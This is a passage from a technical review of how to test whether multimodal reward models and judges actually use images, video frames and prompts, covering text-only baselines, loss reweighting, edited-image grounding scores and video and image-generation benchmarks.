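*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate the quality of images. For some models, a cue in the prompt, such as a description of the image's source, tracked the true quality during training. For the control models, the cue was random. When the test reversed the cues, the correlation between ratings and true quality fell from 0.881 to −0.027 for the model trained with informative source descriptions, while it stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 for the control models. But models trained with two weaker cues, an arbitrary letter and an irrelevant repeated sentence, matched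 their controls when the cue was removed. Those models had learned to judge the image about as well as the controls, but the cue overrode that judgment when it was present.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, by contrast, models learned less from images when they could get the answer from text. One group trained on images alone, and another on the same images with captions that revealed the answer. Both earned the reward, and the captioned group's training accuracy reached 97% to 99%. On tests with images alone, the captioned group had improved by 0.120 on the target skill, compared with 0.323 for the image-only group.

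One difference is that the captions gave the captioned models nearly everything they needed, while a letter that only tracks image quality is a rougher signal. If that is the reason, POVID should be particularly bad training data, because its text alone is enough to decide almost every pair. Consistent with this, POVID transfers worst of the three datasets.

Models can also learn more from the text alone in some tasks than in others. Training on grey images produced much of the usual gain on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, but almost none on the main task in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that training on physics problems with blanked images still raised accuracy, and that the gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the training text.

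### Giving more weight to pairs the text can't settle

Li, Wen and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the twin during training. They train the multimodal model and the text-only twin side by side on the same pairs. For each pair, they multiply the multimodal model's loss by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{multimodal}}}$$

Here each *L* is the usual loss on that pair. The training algorithm treats *w* as a fixed number, so training can't lower the multimodal model's loss by changing *w*. After training, the developers discard the twin, so running the reward model takes no more compute than before.

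On an easy pair, for example, the text-only twin might score the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, while the multimodal model scores it 2 points above. On a hard pair, the twin might score the chosen answer 1 point below the rejected one, while the multimodal model scores it half a point above.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair | Mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only loss | 0.049 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
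| Multimodal loss | 0.127 | 0.474 | 2.127 |
| Weight | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss | 0.035 | 0.348 | 1.063 |

Weighting raises the ratio of the hard pair's loss to the easy pair's from 3.7 to 9.9, so training concentrates more on the pair that was misjudged from the text alone.

The third column shows why the multimodal loss is in the denominator. Suppose both models score the better answer 2 points higher, but the label is wrong. Weighting by the twin's loss alone would give this pair the most weight of the three, so training would focus most on the bad label. The ratio gives it a weight of only 0.5. That is still more than the easy pair gets, and its weighted loss is still the largest of the three, so the method reduces the harm from wrong labels but doesn't eliminate it.

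The paper also derives the weight in an idealised case where each loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the label. If the image removes a share *ρ* of the uncertainty left by the text, the weight is 1/(2 − *ρ*). The weight is therefore 0.5 when the image removes none of that uncertainty and 1 when it removes all of it. On a single pair, the weight can fall below 0.5, as it does for the easy pair, because the multimodal model may do worse than its text-only twin.

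The method raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% on data from a different source than the training data, and lowered it from 91.4% to 90.2% on data from the same source. SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of the model gained less on data from a different source, 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-64 selection. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded that answer. Higher scores are better in every column.

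| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. The standard RLHF-V model was right on 87% of its own test pairs, but when it chose from 64 candidate answers, its choices scored lower on MM-Vet than a single answer generated without selection. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, and GPT-4o's bias toward informative answers may affect the grades.

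These results show that reweighting makes a reward model more useful on new data, but they aren't direct evidence that the model uses images more. Discounting one set of text patterns during training could also push the model towards others that happen to transfer better. *DynaCF* (2026) reweights training pairs to reduce shortcuts in reward models that take no images, so this kind of method can be worthwhile without them. The fall in SFD shows only that the reweighted model's errors overlap less with the twin's. Li, Wen and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the reweighted models lose without images, which would be the natural test.

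### Other evidence and other remedies

Nobody seems to have repeated the full three-dataset experiment on a newer model. An earlier experiment found a similar result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is based on how much more likely an answer has become since training began. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, the project that produced VLFeedback. When they removed all the images from the training pairs, the model did as well as or slightly better than it did with them on MMHalBench, a test for invented content.

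Their remedy adds training pairs in which only the image changes. The model is trained to make the chosen answer more likely given the original image than given a small random crop of it. A text-only model can't learn from such a pair, because the question and answer are identical on both sides. With this and a second term that stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely, Bunny's MMHalBench score rose from 2.28 with ordinary DPO to 2.96 on a scale of 0 to 6, and the share of answers with invented content fell from 56% to 42%. Part of the improvement may come from saying less, since on another benchmark, AMBER, the model's descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the pictures, compared with 74.1% after ordinary DPO.

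*PEA-DPO* (2026) argues that multimodal DPO can still be insensitive to images. It measures how much more plausible an answer becomes when the image is added to the prompt, and compares that increase for the chosen and rejected answers. The analysis of each training pair therefore includes an image-blind pass. Pairwise accuracy alone wouldn't reveal whether a model prefers the right answer with almost no contribution from the image, which can happen.

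A blind pass can also correct a model after training. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) does this for classification by subtracting fractions of the text-only and image-only predictions from the full prediction. One could likewise subtract a blind twin's score from a reward model's score, but this would also remove sound judgments about the text, such as a penalty for an answer that contradicts itself.

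Zhang and colleagues try to fix the data instead. They usually have one model write all the answers to a prompt, so that style and authorship are weaker clues to which is better. When every answer is good, they add noise to the image and have the same model answer again, which produces mistakes in its usual style. When every answer is bad, though, they give a different model the reference answer and have it write a better one, which reintroduces some of the difference in authorship.

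They also train on VLFeedback and POVID after cleaning them. Their filter first corrects some labels by a vote among reward models. It then keeps the pairs that their current reward model ranks as labelled and sends the rest to several vision-language models for relabelling. This should catch wrong labels, but a pair whose wording reveals the answer will usually pass, so the filter does little about shortcuts. The twin's weights would reduce the influence of such pairs. Their trained model scores 83.5% on VL-RewardBench with images, and running it without them would show how much of that score depends on the images.

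*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge to describe the images first, list the claims in each answer, and check those claims against its description before scoring. The judge earns one reward for a correct verdict and another for a verdict that reverses when the two answers swap places. Neither reward requires the description to come from the image. The paper acknowledges that a model could invent a consistent description and still earn the second reward, and that pairs which can be judged from the text alone give it no added incentive to use the images. The judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but the paper's tests with wrong and blank images used the model before this training, so they don't show whether the training made it rely on images more.

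## What do blank, shuffled and edited images show that removing the image does not?

When the image is removed, a judge may change its verdict because it was relying on what the image showed. But it may also be reacting to the lack of an image, for example by marking down every answer it can't check. Counting the changed verdicts doesn't distinguish these explanations.

Other models describe the missing image and reason from that description. The models Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of a kind common in evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. A judge that does this might check an answer against an imaginary picture suggested by the answer, and reach the same verdict as it did with the real image.

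Experimenters can learn more by keeping an image in the prompt and changing what it shows than by removing it. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with nine judges in a set of tests called GroundJudge. The judges scored one worked solution at a time instead of comparing two answers, and the researchers converted each score into a favourable or unfavourable verdict. The tests used 100 items from ChartQA (questions about charts), 104 from HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions meant to provoke visual mistakes), 16 from MathVista (yes-or-no questions about bar charts) and 22 from ScienceQA (questions about a map of the United States).

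### Blank and mismatched images

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when a blank image, or an image from another item, replaced the real one. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Judge | Blank image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 67 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40 | 54 |
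| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 22 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 4 | 8 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 73 | 60 |

The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts with a blank image and 57% with a mismatched one. The four general models with public weights changed only 24% with a blank image and 41% with a mismatched one. Random variation can't explain differences this large, because re-encoding the real image, which leaves its content the same, changed only 3.8% of verdicts on average.

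Khanbayov and Kurban interpret the proprietary judges' pattern as a response to the presence of an image rather than to its content. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ChartQA, which changed 95% of its verdicts when the image was blank but only 35% when it came from another item. The open-weight judges' pattern suggests that they respond to content at least some of the time, because they often reach the same verdict from the text when they have no visual information, but an image from another item can still change it.

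The two groups are less distinct than their averages suggest. Claude accounts for most of the proprietary judges' gap, and without it their averages are 73% and 65%. GPT-4o follows the open-weight pattern. The results also depend on the dataset. On HallusionBench, a blank image changed more verdicts than a mismatched one for eight of the nine judges, including all four general open-weight judges.

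It is also unclear how many verdicts should change. A judge can sensibly refuse to endorse a claim about a blank image. With a mismatched image, a good judge should usually reject a solution it had accepted, but it should keep rejecting one that was already wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the solution may by chance be right about the mismatched image. A high rate of change is therefore not a sign of a good judge. Across the nine judges, the rate of change with blank images correlated only moderately (0.54) with the more direct measure of image use described below, and with so few judges the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to strong.

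A mismatched image can also do more harm than a blank one on preference pairs. Kumar and colleagues tested the untrained model behind MJ1 on pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, using the same describe-and-check method. They ran it with the real images, with images from other pairs, and with a grey square. Accuracy fell towards chance with both replacements. They also swapped the order of the two answers and measured how often the same answer still won. This consistency was highest with the real images and lowest with images from other pairs.

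The proposed explanation is that a model shown a grey square makes up observations, which may happen to agree with the answers, while a model shown the wrong picture describes it accurately, and neither answer fits that description. If this is right, the low consistency with shuffled images is evidence that the model was reading them.

The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. On the reasoning pairs, the model scored only 55.1% with the real images, so its accuracy could fall only about 5 points before reaching chance. The other pairs came from an image-editing task where the answers are images, so replacing them would remove what the judge is supposed to compare.

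### Making a false claim true

A more direct test changes one detail in the image that determines whether a claim is true. Suppose a solution claims that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, but the bar is red. A judge that uses the chart should reject the solution. The experimenter then colours the bar blue and gives the judge the same text. The claim is now true, so the judge should accept it.

To build each test item, Khanbayov and Kurban took a correct solution and replaced one visual claim with a plausible false one, keeping the rest of the text consistent with it. They then edited the image to make the false claim true. In ChartQA they changed the value of a bar, and in ScienceQA they highlighted a different state on the map.

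They define the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) as

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

where Δ<sub>flip</sub> is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, and Δ<sub>null</sub> is the share that change when the original image is merely re-encoded. Subtracting Δ<sub>null</sub> removes changes that have nothing to do with the content. For example, if the edit changes 50% of verdicts and re-encoding changes 4%, the VGS is 0.46.

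VGS measures whether a judge uses the image, not whether it does so correctly. A judge that ignores images scores 0. One that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because its verdict also changes whenever the correct verdict does.

Editing can leave visible traces, and a judge might react to those instead of the new content. To check this, Khanbayov and Kurban made the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the image and used that as the control in place of re-encoding. For eight of the judges, this changed the VGS by an average of only 0.025.

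They also measured how often a judge scores the correct solution above the corrupted one when the image is unedited. This detection rate is pairwise accuracy on pairs that differ in one visual claim, so it is close to what a preference benchmark measures. Ties count as failures, so the rate can fall well below 50%.

The table gives both measures for the two larger datasets.

| Judge | ChartQA, VGS | Detection | HallusionBench, VGS | Detection |
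|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 72% | 0.55 | 94% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 69% | 0.44 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 63% | 0.26 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 48% | 0.30 | 62% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 66% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 58% | 0.38 | 63% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 65% | 0.15 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 21% | 0.19 | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.05 | 51% | 0.02 | 41% |

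Claude's results on ChartQA support the idea that it was reacting to the presence of a chart. Its verdicts hardly ever changed to match the edits, and it detected only 21% of the visual errors. It caught 82% of the logical errors that the researchers inserted into the same solutions, but a judge can find those errors without the chart.

### Why a low grounding score can be misleading

A judge can use every image it receives and still get a low VGS, because its verdict won't change in response to an edit it doesn't detect.

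Suppose a judge accepts a solution only when its claim matches what the judge reads in the image. The judge reads the relevant detail correctly in 80 of 100 original images, so it detects 80 of the inserted errors. It reads the new detail correctly in only 50 of the edited images, so only those 50 verdicts change from unfavourable to favourable. If re-encoding changes 4 verdicts, the VGS is 0.46, compared with a detection rate of 0.80, even though the judge based every verdict on the image.

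In general, if *r*<sub>original</sub> and *r*<sub>edited</sub> are the shares of images that the judge reads correctly before and after editing, then

$$\text{detection} - \text{VGS} = (r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{edited}}) + \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

The VGS falls short of the detection rate because of missed edits and unstable verdicts, provided three assumptions hold. The verdict must depend on the image only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim, the true and false claims must be equally plausible without the image, and the judge must never misread the original in exactly the way that makes the false claim look true. The last assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so the formula is less reliable for HallusionBench and MathVista.

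The VGS was below the detection rate for all nine judges on both of the larger datasets, by an average of 0.32. By the formula, a typical judge read the edited images correctly only 54% as often as the originals. Khanbayov and Kurban derived the formula after seeing this pattern, so they wrote down a prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. As predicted, its VGS was below its detection rate on all four datasets.

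The most extreme example is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA. It detected the error in all 22 items, which it could hardly have done if it ignored the map. Yet its VGS was 0.00, and none of its verdicts changed when the image was blank or mismatched. Someone who ran only those three tests would conclude that the judge ignored the map.

A missed edit probably doesn't explain this case, though. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 when the researchers edited the map, but scores rarely crossed the threshold between a favourable and an unfavourable verdict. Detection doesn't depend on that threshold, because it compares the scores of two solutions directly. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked the judge what the map showed, the result also differed by 0.86 from its detection rate, although the formula assumes the two are equal.

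The example still shows that a VGS of zero doesn't mean that a judge ignores images. It is also a reason to test reward models on their scores instead of converted verdicts, because reward models rank answers and a change from 8.2 to 6.5 could easily reverse a ranking. Khanbayov and Kurban define a score-based VGS but report the verdict-based one because judges use the scale differently.

### What a judge can detect from the text alone

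A high detection rate is evidence of image use only if a judge couldn't detect the errors without the image. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore ran the detection test without the image on the five open-weight judges to get a text-only reference rate. If the two solutions are equally plausible as text, this rate should be 50%, or lower with ties.

This check exposed a serious flaw in the ScienceQA items, since judges without the map were detecting almost every error. It took the researchers three changes to fix it:

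1. The solutions named the highlighted state. A corrupted solution might give the capital of Wyoming as Denver, which anyone who knows some geography can reject. The researchers removed the name.
2. The question named the state as well, so they removed it there too. Text-only detection stayed near 100%.
3. The false capital was almost never one of the question's four options, so a judge could rule it out by reading the list. The researchers kept only items where they could use one of the listed wrong answers.

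The last change cut the dataset from 48 items to 22 and lowered the text-only rates to between 36% and 64%. If Llama-3.2-Vision had a 64% chance of detecting each error without the map, it would detect all 22 about once in 18,000 attempts.

Park and colleagues also show how much the text can help. Their judges chose the correct answer over an altered copy more than 80% of the time when the copy had both a wrong visual detail and damaged reasoning. When only the visual detail was wrong, accuracy dropped by more than 10%.

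The reference rates also weaken some of Khanbayov and Kurban's conclusions. Among the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, they found six with a VGS below 0.20 and a detection rate above 50%. They call all six certified false alarms, cases where an auditor who relied on the VGS would wrongly reject a judge that uses the image. But Llama-3.2-Vision's detection rate of 51% on ChartQA is well within sampling error of 50%, and InternVL3's 56% on MathVista is only 9 of 16 items. On HallusionBench, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision detected 58% and 56% of errors, while at least one judge reached 60% without the image.

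That leaves Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (71% detection, VGS of 0.19) as the two convincing cases. Even Claude's case relies on other judges' text-only rates, because the researchers didn't measure these rates for the proprietary judges. Some of the other four cases may also be real false alarms, since a judge that often gives ties without the image would have a reference rate well below 50%.

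### Is a missed edit always harmless?

Khanbayov and Kurban count an edit as missed if the judge either didn't detect the change or detected it but followed its language prior instead of the image. It seems too generous to call the second case a false alarm, since a grounding test is supposed to find that fault. Park and colleagues found that judges often misrank answers to visual questions they can answer correctly, which suggests that the second case does happen.

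The detection rate uses the kind of image a judge will be given in practice, while the VGS depends on images that the experimenter has altered. This is the best argument for the detection rate, and it is reasonable if the judge will mostly be given typical images. But a judge that relies on what images usually show will do well on typical images and badly on surprising ones, and a detection test on typical images won't reveal this.

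Khanbayov and Kurban changed ChartQA bars by different amounts to test whether judges missed edits because the changes were too small. For three of the four judges, larger changes did not affect more verdicts, and for the fourth they affected very slightly more. Size therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the judges missed the edits, and why they missed them remains unclear.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of images, nearly all with errors that the researchers inserted by rule. They tried to include ordinary photographs from the GQA dataset, but after seven rounds of improvements, human reviewers still found only 70% of the edits valid. In more than half of the failures, people couldn't see that the colour had changed. The researchers had required 95%, so they left GQA out. It is therefore uncertain whether the results apply to photographs, which make up much of the main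 preference benchmarks.

The samples are also small, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the two larger datasets, 11 on ScienceQA and 12.5 on MathVista. The MathVista results are biased as well, because three of the four judges checked scored correct solutions ending in "yes" at about 7 to 9 out of 10, but equally correct ones ending in "no" at only 3 to 5.

Most of the judges are also old now. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was tested in August 2026 and had the highest averages for both VGS (0.70) and detection rate (87%). This suggests that newer judges follow images better, but it is only one model.

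Neither measure reliably predicted how well a judge would choose among several solutions. VisualPRM had the second-highest average VGS, but it picked a visually wrong solution for 42% of ChartQA questions. Claude did much better, although it detected only 21% of the errors in pairs. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that a judge that does not distinguish between solutions can rank the correct one first by default, so Claude's result may not reflect skill at choosing.

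### Images that should make no difference

A task in which the image is irrelevant can also test whether a model reacts to the mere presence of an image. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, MIST, made up of 200 sentences that each contain a phrase that can be figurative or literal, such as "John was ready to hit the sack". Thirteen vision-language judges rated how each sentence used its phrase, choosing one of four labels from fully figurative to fully literal.

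The judges labelled each sentence without an image, with an aligned image that showed the right meaning, and with a misleading image that showed the other meaning. Their instructions were to ignore the image. As a control, the researchers kept the image but deleted that instruction. The table shows, for some of the judges, the percentage of labels that changed.

| Judge | Aligned image added | Misleading image added | Instruction deleted |
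|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| Average of all thirteen | 20.5 | 19.4 | 11.6 |

An aligned image changed about as many labels as a misleading one, and for every judge both changed more labels than deleting the instruction did. For GPT-5.2, the difference was only 1 or 2 points. The prompts with an image also included the paragraph about ignoring it, so that paragraph may account for some of the changes. Omar and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts that never mentioned the image.

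The data don't quite support their conclusion that the labels depend on whether an image is present, and not on which of the two images it is. If that were true, swapping the aligned image for the misleading one should have changed almost no labels, but the labels differed in 17.1% of cases. Only 37% of these differences moved the label towards the meaning shown in the image, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The judges may have been overcorrecting for an image they had been told to ignore.

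Accuracy hardly changed, however. The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 54.4% of labels without an image, 53.7% with an aligned image and 54.7% with a misleading one, so adding an image corrected about as many labels as it made wrong.

MIST tests how models label sentences, not how they rank answers in preference pairs. Both of its images relate to the phrase, so it doesn't show how judges react to an unrelated picture. The models also ran with their reasoning modes turned off. A similar test for reward models could add pictures to text-only preference pairs, where the better answer stays the same whatever the picture shows.

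## What is the equivalent test for video and for generated images?

A test can remove a video's content in stages. Suppose two answers disagree about whether a man opened the fridge before or after he sat down. One frame may show him sitting, but not whether he had already opened the fridge. All the frames in random order show both events, but not which came first. Choosing between the answers requires the frames in their original order.

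Each input in the table keeps everything in the row above and adds one thing.

| What the evaluator receives | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | Whatever the wording gives away |
| One frame | Appearance: objects, people, setting |
| Many frames, shuffled | Appearance at other moments |
| Short segments, shuffled | Motion within each segment |
| The whole video | The order of events |

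For video, the equivalent of a mismatched image is a video from another item. Experimenters should run the text-only test both with and without a transcript of the speech, because the transcript is text but comes from the video. A single frame is a much shorter input than a model usually gets, but repeating the frame would keep the length the same.

### Benchmarks for video understanding

The best single-frame evidence comes from *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested six reward models on its 1,563 preference pairs with between 1 and 64 frames. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a vision-language model trained to judge answers, rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. The gain is too large to be chance, but the extra frames may have helped by showing motion or just by showing more of the scene. Two Qwen2.5-VL models showed less clear gains, and MM-RLHF-Reward got slightly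 worse with more frames.

Zhang and colleagues publish no text-only, shuffled-frame or wrong-video scores, and their filtering makes a text-only score hard to predict. For three of the five categories, they had a strong model answer each question without the video and dropped the questions it got right. Like VL-RewardBench's filter, this can reverse a pattern in the text. The only yes-or-no questions left are those the model guessed wrong, so if the model always gave an answer, it would score 0% on those pairs without the video.

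This may be part of the reason why most open models score below 50% on the short-answer perception pairs even with the video. InternVideo2.5-8B, a model built for video, gets 21.3%. (A second filter dropped questions that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly with the video, which could have a similar effect.)

The safety pairs probably favour a blind evaluator, because the safe answer is right in all 351 of them. An evaluator that prefers refusals could do well without the video, even though the questions sound harmless and only the video reveals the danger. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the question is how to develop the device shown, and the chosen answer is a one-sentence refusal. LLaVA-Critic-72B scores 88.0% on these pairs, and a text-only run would show how much of that score depends on the video.

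*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VURB, a benchmark of 2,100 pairs of long, reasoned answers. The answers in each pair are matched in length to within 25%, but five different models wrote the answers, so a model's style may still help predict the label. VURB doesn't seem to have a published text-only or single-frame score.

Anyone who runs a blind baseline will first need to work out what guessing would score. VURB collects eight verdicts from a judge on each pair, in random order, and counts the pair as correct only if the chosen answer wins more often than the rejected one. A judge that guesses afresh each time scores 36.3% on average, because four-four ties count as errors, while one that guesses once per pair and keeps choosing the same answer averages 50%, almost 14 points higher.

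Wei and colleagues compare every model with 50%, but coin tosses would score 25% with two verdicts per pair and 36.3% with eight. Flex-Judge, which was trained on text preferences, gets 26.2% and 37.3%, so it may have learned nothing that transfers to video. Wei and colleagues also read R1-Reward's 49.8% as a failure to transfer fully, but that score could be well above guessing.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Omni-RewardBench, which covers nine tasks, including video understanding. The paper doesn't seem to report blind or frame-count scores either. The benchmark's pairs come with a written criterion, which can make the video unnecessary. In one example, the question is what a boy did in a room. One answer lists his actions in sequence, and the other says only that he was tidying up. One criterion requires a concrete, sequential description and another requires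 a highly abstract one, so anyone can match the criteria to the answers without watching the video.

In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) tried harder than the others to keep the answer out of the text. Their 630 pairs concern collections of about 100 hours of video, and the wrong answers change only visible details, such as a colour or a gesture. They also had two language models rank the correct answer and four increasingly wrong ones from the text alone, and rejected a set if both models recovered the exact order.

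That check is weak because a set of five answers passes if a model gets any part of the order wrong, even when it ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly. Length also remains a clue. The longer answer is right in only 41.7% of the final pairs, so always picking the shorter one would score up to 58.3%. Nine of the ten open-weight judges scored less than that, even with frames and a transcript or audio.

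Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered judges' scores by 2 to 7 points. The drop from removing frames was small even though every error is visual. However, the judges often didn't have the right frames to begin with. They received 128 frames, and the best search method put both relevant segments in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge uses a frame that shows the error.

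### Do reward models notice the order of frames?

Varying the number of frames can't show whether a reward model uses their order, because accuracy may rise just from seeing more of the scene. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested order using videos made by a text-to-video model. It cut each clip into six segments, moved every segment to a new position, and checked whether reward models scored the original higher. People preferred the original in all 45 pairs they rated. The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, scored the original higher in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs, and six of the nine did so in 50% or fewer. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, got 58.9%.

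This differs slightly from the shuffled-frame control because the videos here are the answers, and only one of them is shuffled. But a model that can't distinguish a shuffled clip from the original would probably produce much the same results if the input video were shuffled.

More frames didn't reliably improve accuracy. Going from four frames to each model's maximum raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across eleven models. VideoReward gained 16.9 points at its best setting, reaching 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points.

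PickScore is a useful baseline here because it scores frames independently and so cannot use their order. It scored 45.0%, about three standard errors below 50%. Presumably the six frames it sampled differed between the two versions of a clip, and that difference alone moved the score. A score a few points above 50% would therefore be weak evidence that a model had used the order of the frames.

Li, He and colleagues trained two small models on altered videos, and the models reached 84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts, so the difference is learnable. But the models may have learned to spot the sudden jumps between segments, which doesn't require knowing what should happen first.

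### Hiding the prompt when the answers are pictures

For generated images, the equivalent test hides the prompt, because removing the images would leave the judge with nothing to compare. The judge sees only the two images and has to predict which one people preferred. An experimenter could also give the judge another item's prompt, or train an otherwise identical judge without prompts. On Omni-RewardBench, the test would also have to hide the written criterion, since it often repeats part of the prompt.

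A high score would mean that people's choices can be predicted from looks alone. Success on the benchmark would then be weak evidence that a model had checked the picture against the prompt. The choices wouldn't be wrong, because people do care about looks.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, show where looks enter the score. They split the reward *r*(*x*, *c*) for image *x* and prompt *c* into the image's average score over all prompts and a remainder:

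$$r(x, c) = \bar r(x) + \tilde r(x, c), \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[r(x, c)\big]$$

When two images are compared under one prompt, the first term doesn't cancel, so a reward model can reduce its training loss by learning which pictures look good, just as it can with written answers that sound good. The formula also suggests an easy prompt-blind baseline, which is to score each picture against many unrelated prompts and rank the pictures by their average scores. There doesn't seem to be a published accuracy for this or any other prompt-blind test on the main image benchmarks.

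### Preference accuracy and visual reasoning

In related work, Su and colleagues measured preference accuracy on ImageRewardDB, where people compared images made from the same prompt. To measure visual reasoning, they gave the reward model one image with two captions, one true and one false. Because both captions are paired with the same image, its appearance can't favour either one. They built these pairs from existing tests of counting, spatial relations and how words combine. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 50%. The average covers eight tests, including Winoground (captions with the same words rearranged) and WhatsUp (positions of objects).

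| Model | ImageRewardDB | Visual reasoning, average | Winoground | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 |

The first four models were trained on human preferences, and none of them combines strong preference prediction with strong visual reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the general model that HPSv3 was built from. Su and colleagues used it as a reward model by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the caption and taking the probability of "Yes" as the score. Preference training raised its accuracy on ImageRewardDB by 10.2 points and lowered its visual reasoning score by 12.9 points.

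HPSv2 can't identify object positions, at least on WhatsUp, yet it predicts the preferences in ImageRewardDB almost as well as HPSv3. So identifying positions correctly adds little to a model's score on ImageRewardDB. This doesn't prove that the preferences depend only on how good the images look, because few of the prompts may specify positions, and HPSv2 may still detect when an image shows the wrong subject.

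The reversed test cancels the part of the score that depends only on the picture, but not any part that depends only on the caption. If false captions sound less natural, a model could reject them without using the image, so these tests need an image-blind baseline too. Winoground largely avoids this problem because each caption is true of one image and false of another. A fixed preference between captions therefore averages 50%. HPSv3 scores 16.6 points below its parent model on Winoground, so caption preferences alone don't explain its loss of visual reasoning.

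Su and colleagues reduced this trade-off by training a smaller model on ImageRewardDB mixed with pairs that share an image but differ in caption. The model reached 66.3% on ImageRewardDB and kept much more of its visual reasoning than the other preference-trained models. Updating fewer weights didn't achieve this, nor did averaging the trained weights with the original model's.

### Looks and generator names in video generation

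Generated video provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can succeed without checking the prompt. In one part of IsoVRBench, the preferred video comes from a stronger generator than the rejected one. In another, the same generator makes both videos, but the rejected one comes from a prompt with one attribute changed or removed. VideoScore v1 picks the stronger generator's video 81.5% of the time against one weaker generator and 78.8% against another. On the pairs whose prompts differ in one attribute, it picks the preferred video 49.6% of the time, compared with 98% for people.

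Li, He and colleagues also built a baseline that receives only the names of the two generators, not the prompt or the videos. It picks the generator that won more of their comparisons in separate data. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of nine reward models on three sets of human preferences.

| Benchmark | Generator names only | VideoReward | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
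| GenAI-Bench | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

A reward model doesn't receive the generators' names, so it could match this baseline only by recognising each generator's style. VideoReward may do some of this. On VBench-2.0, it overrates the two generators that were in its training data and underrates the other two. With only four generators, though, that pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

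### The score for always giving the same answer

A judge that can use neither the prompt nor the pictures can still pick the same position every time. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, always giving the more common label scores 53.2% (the label prior).

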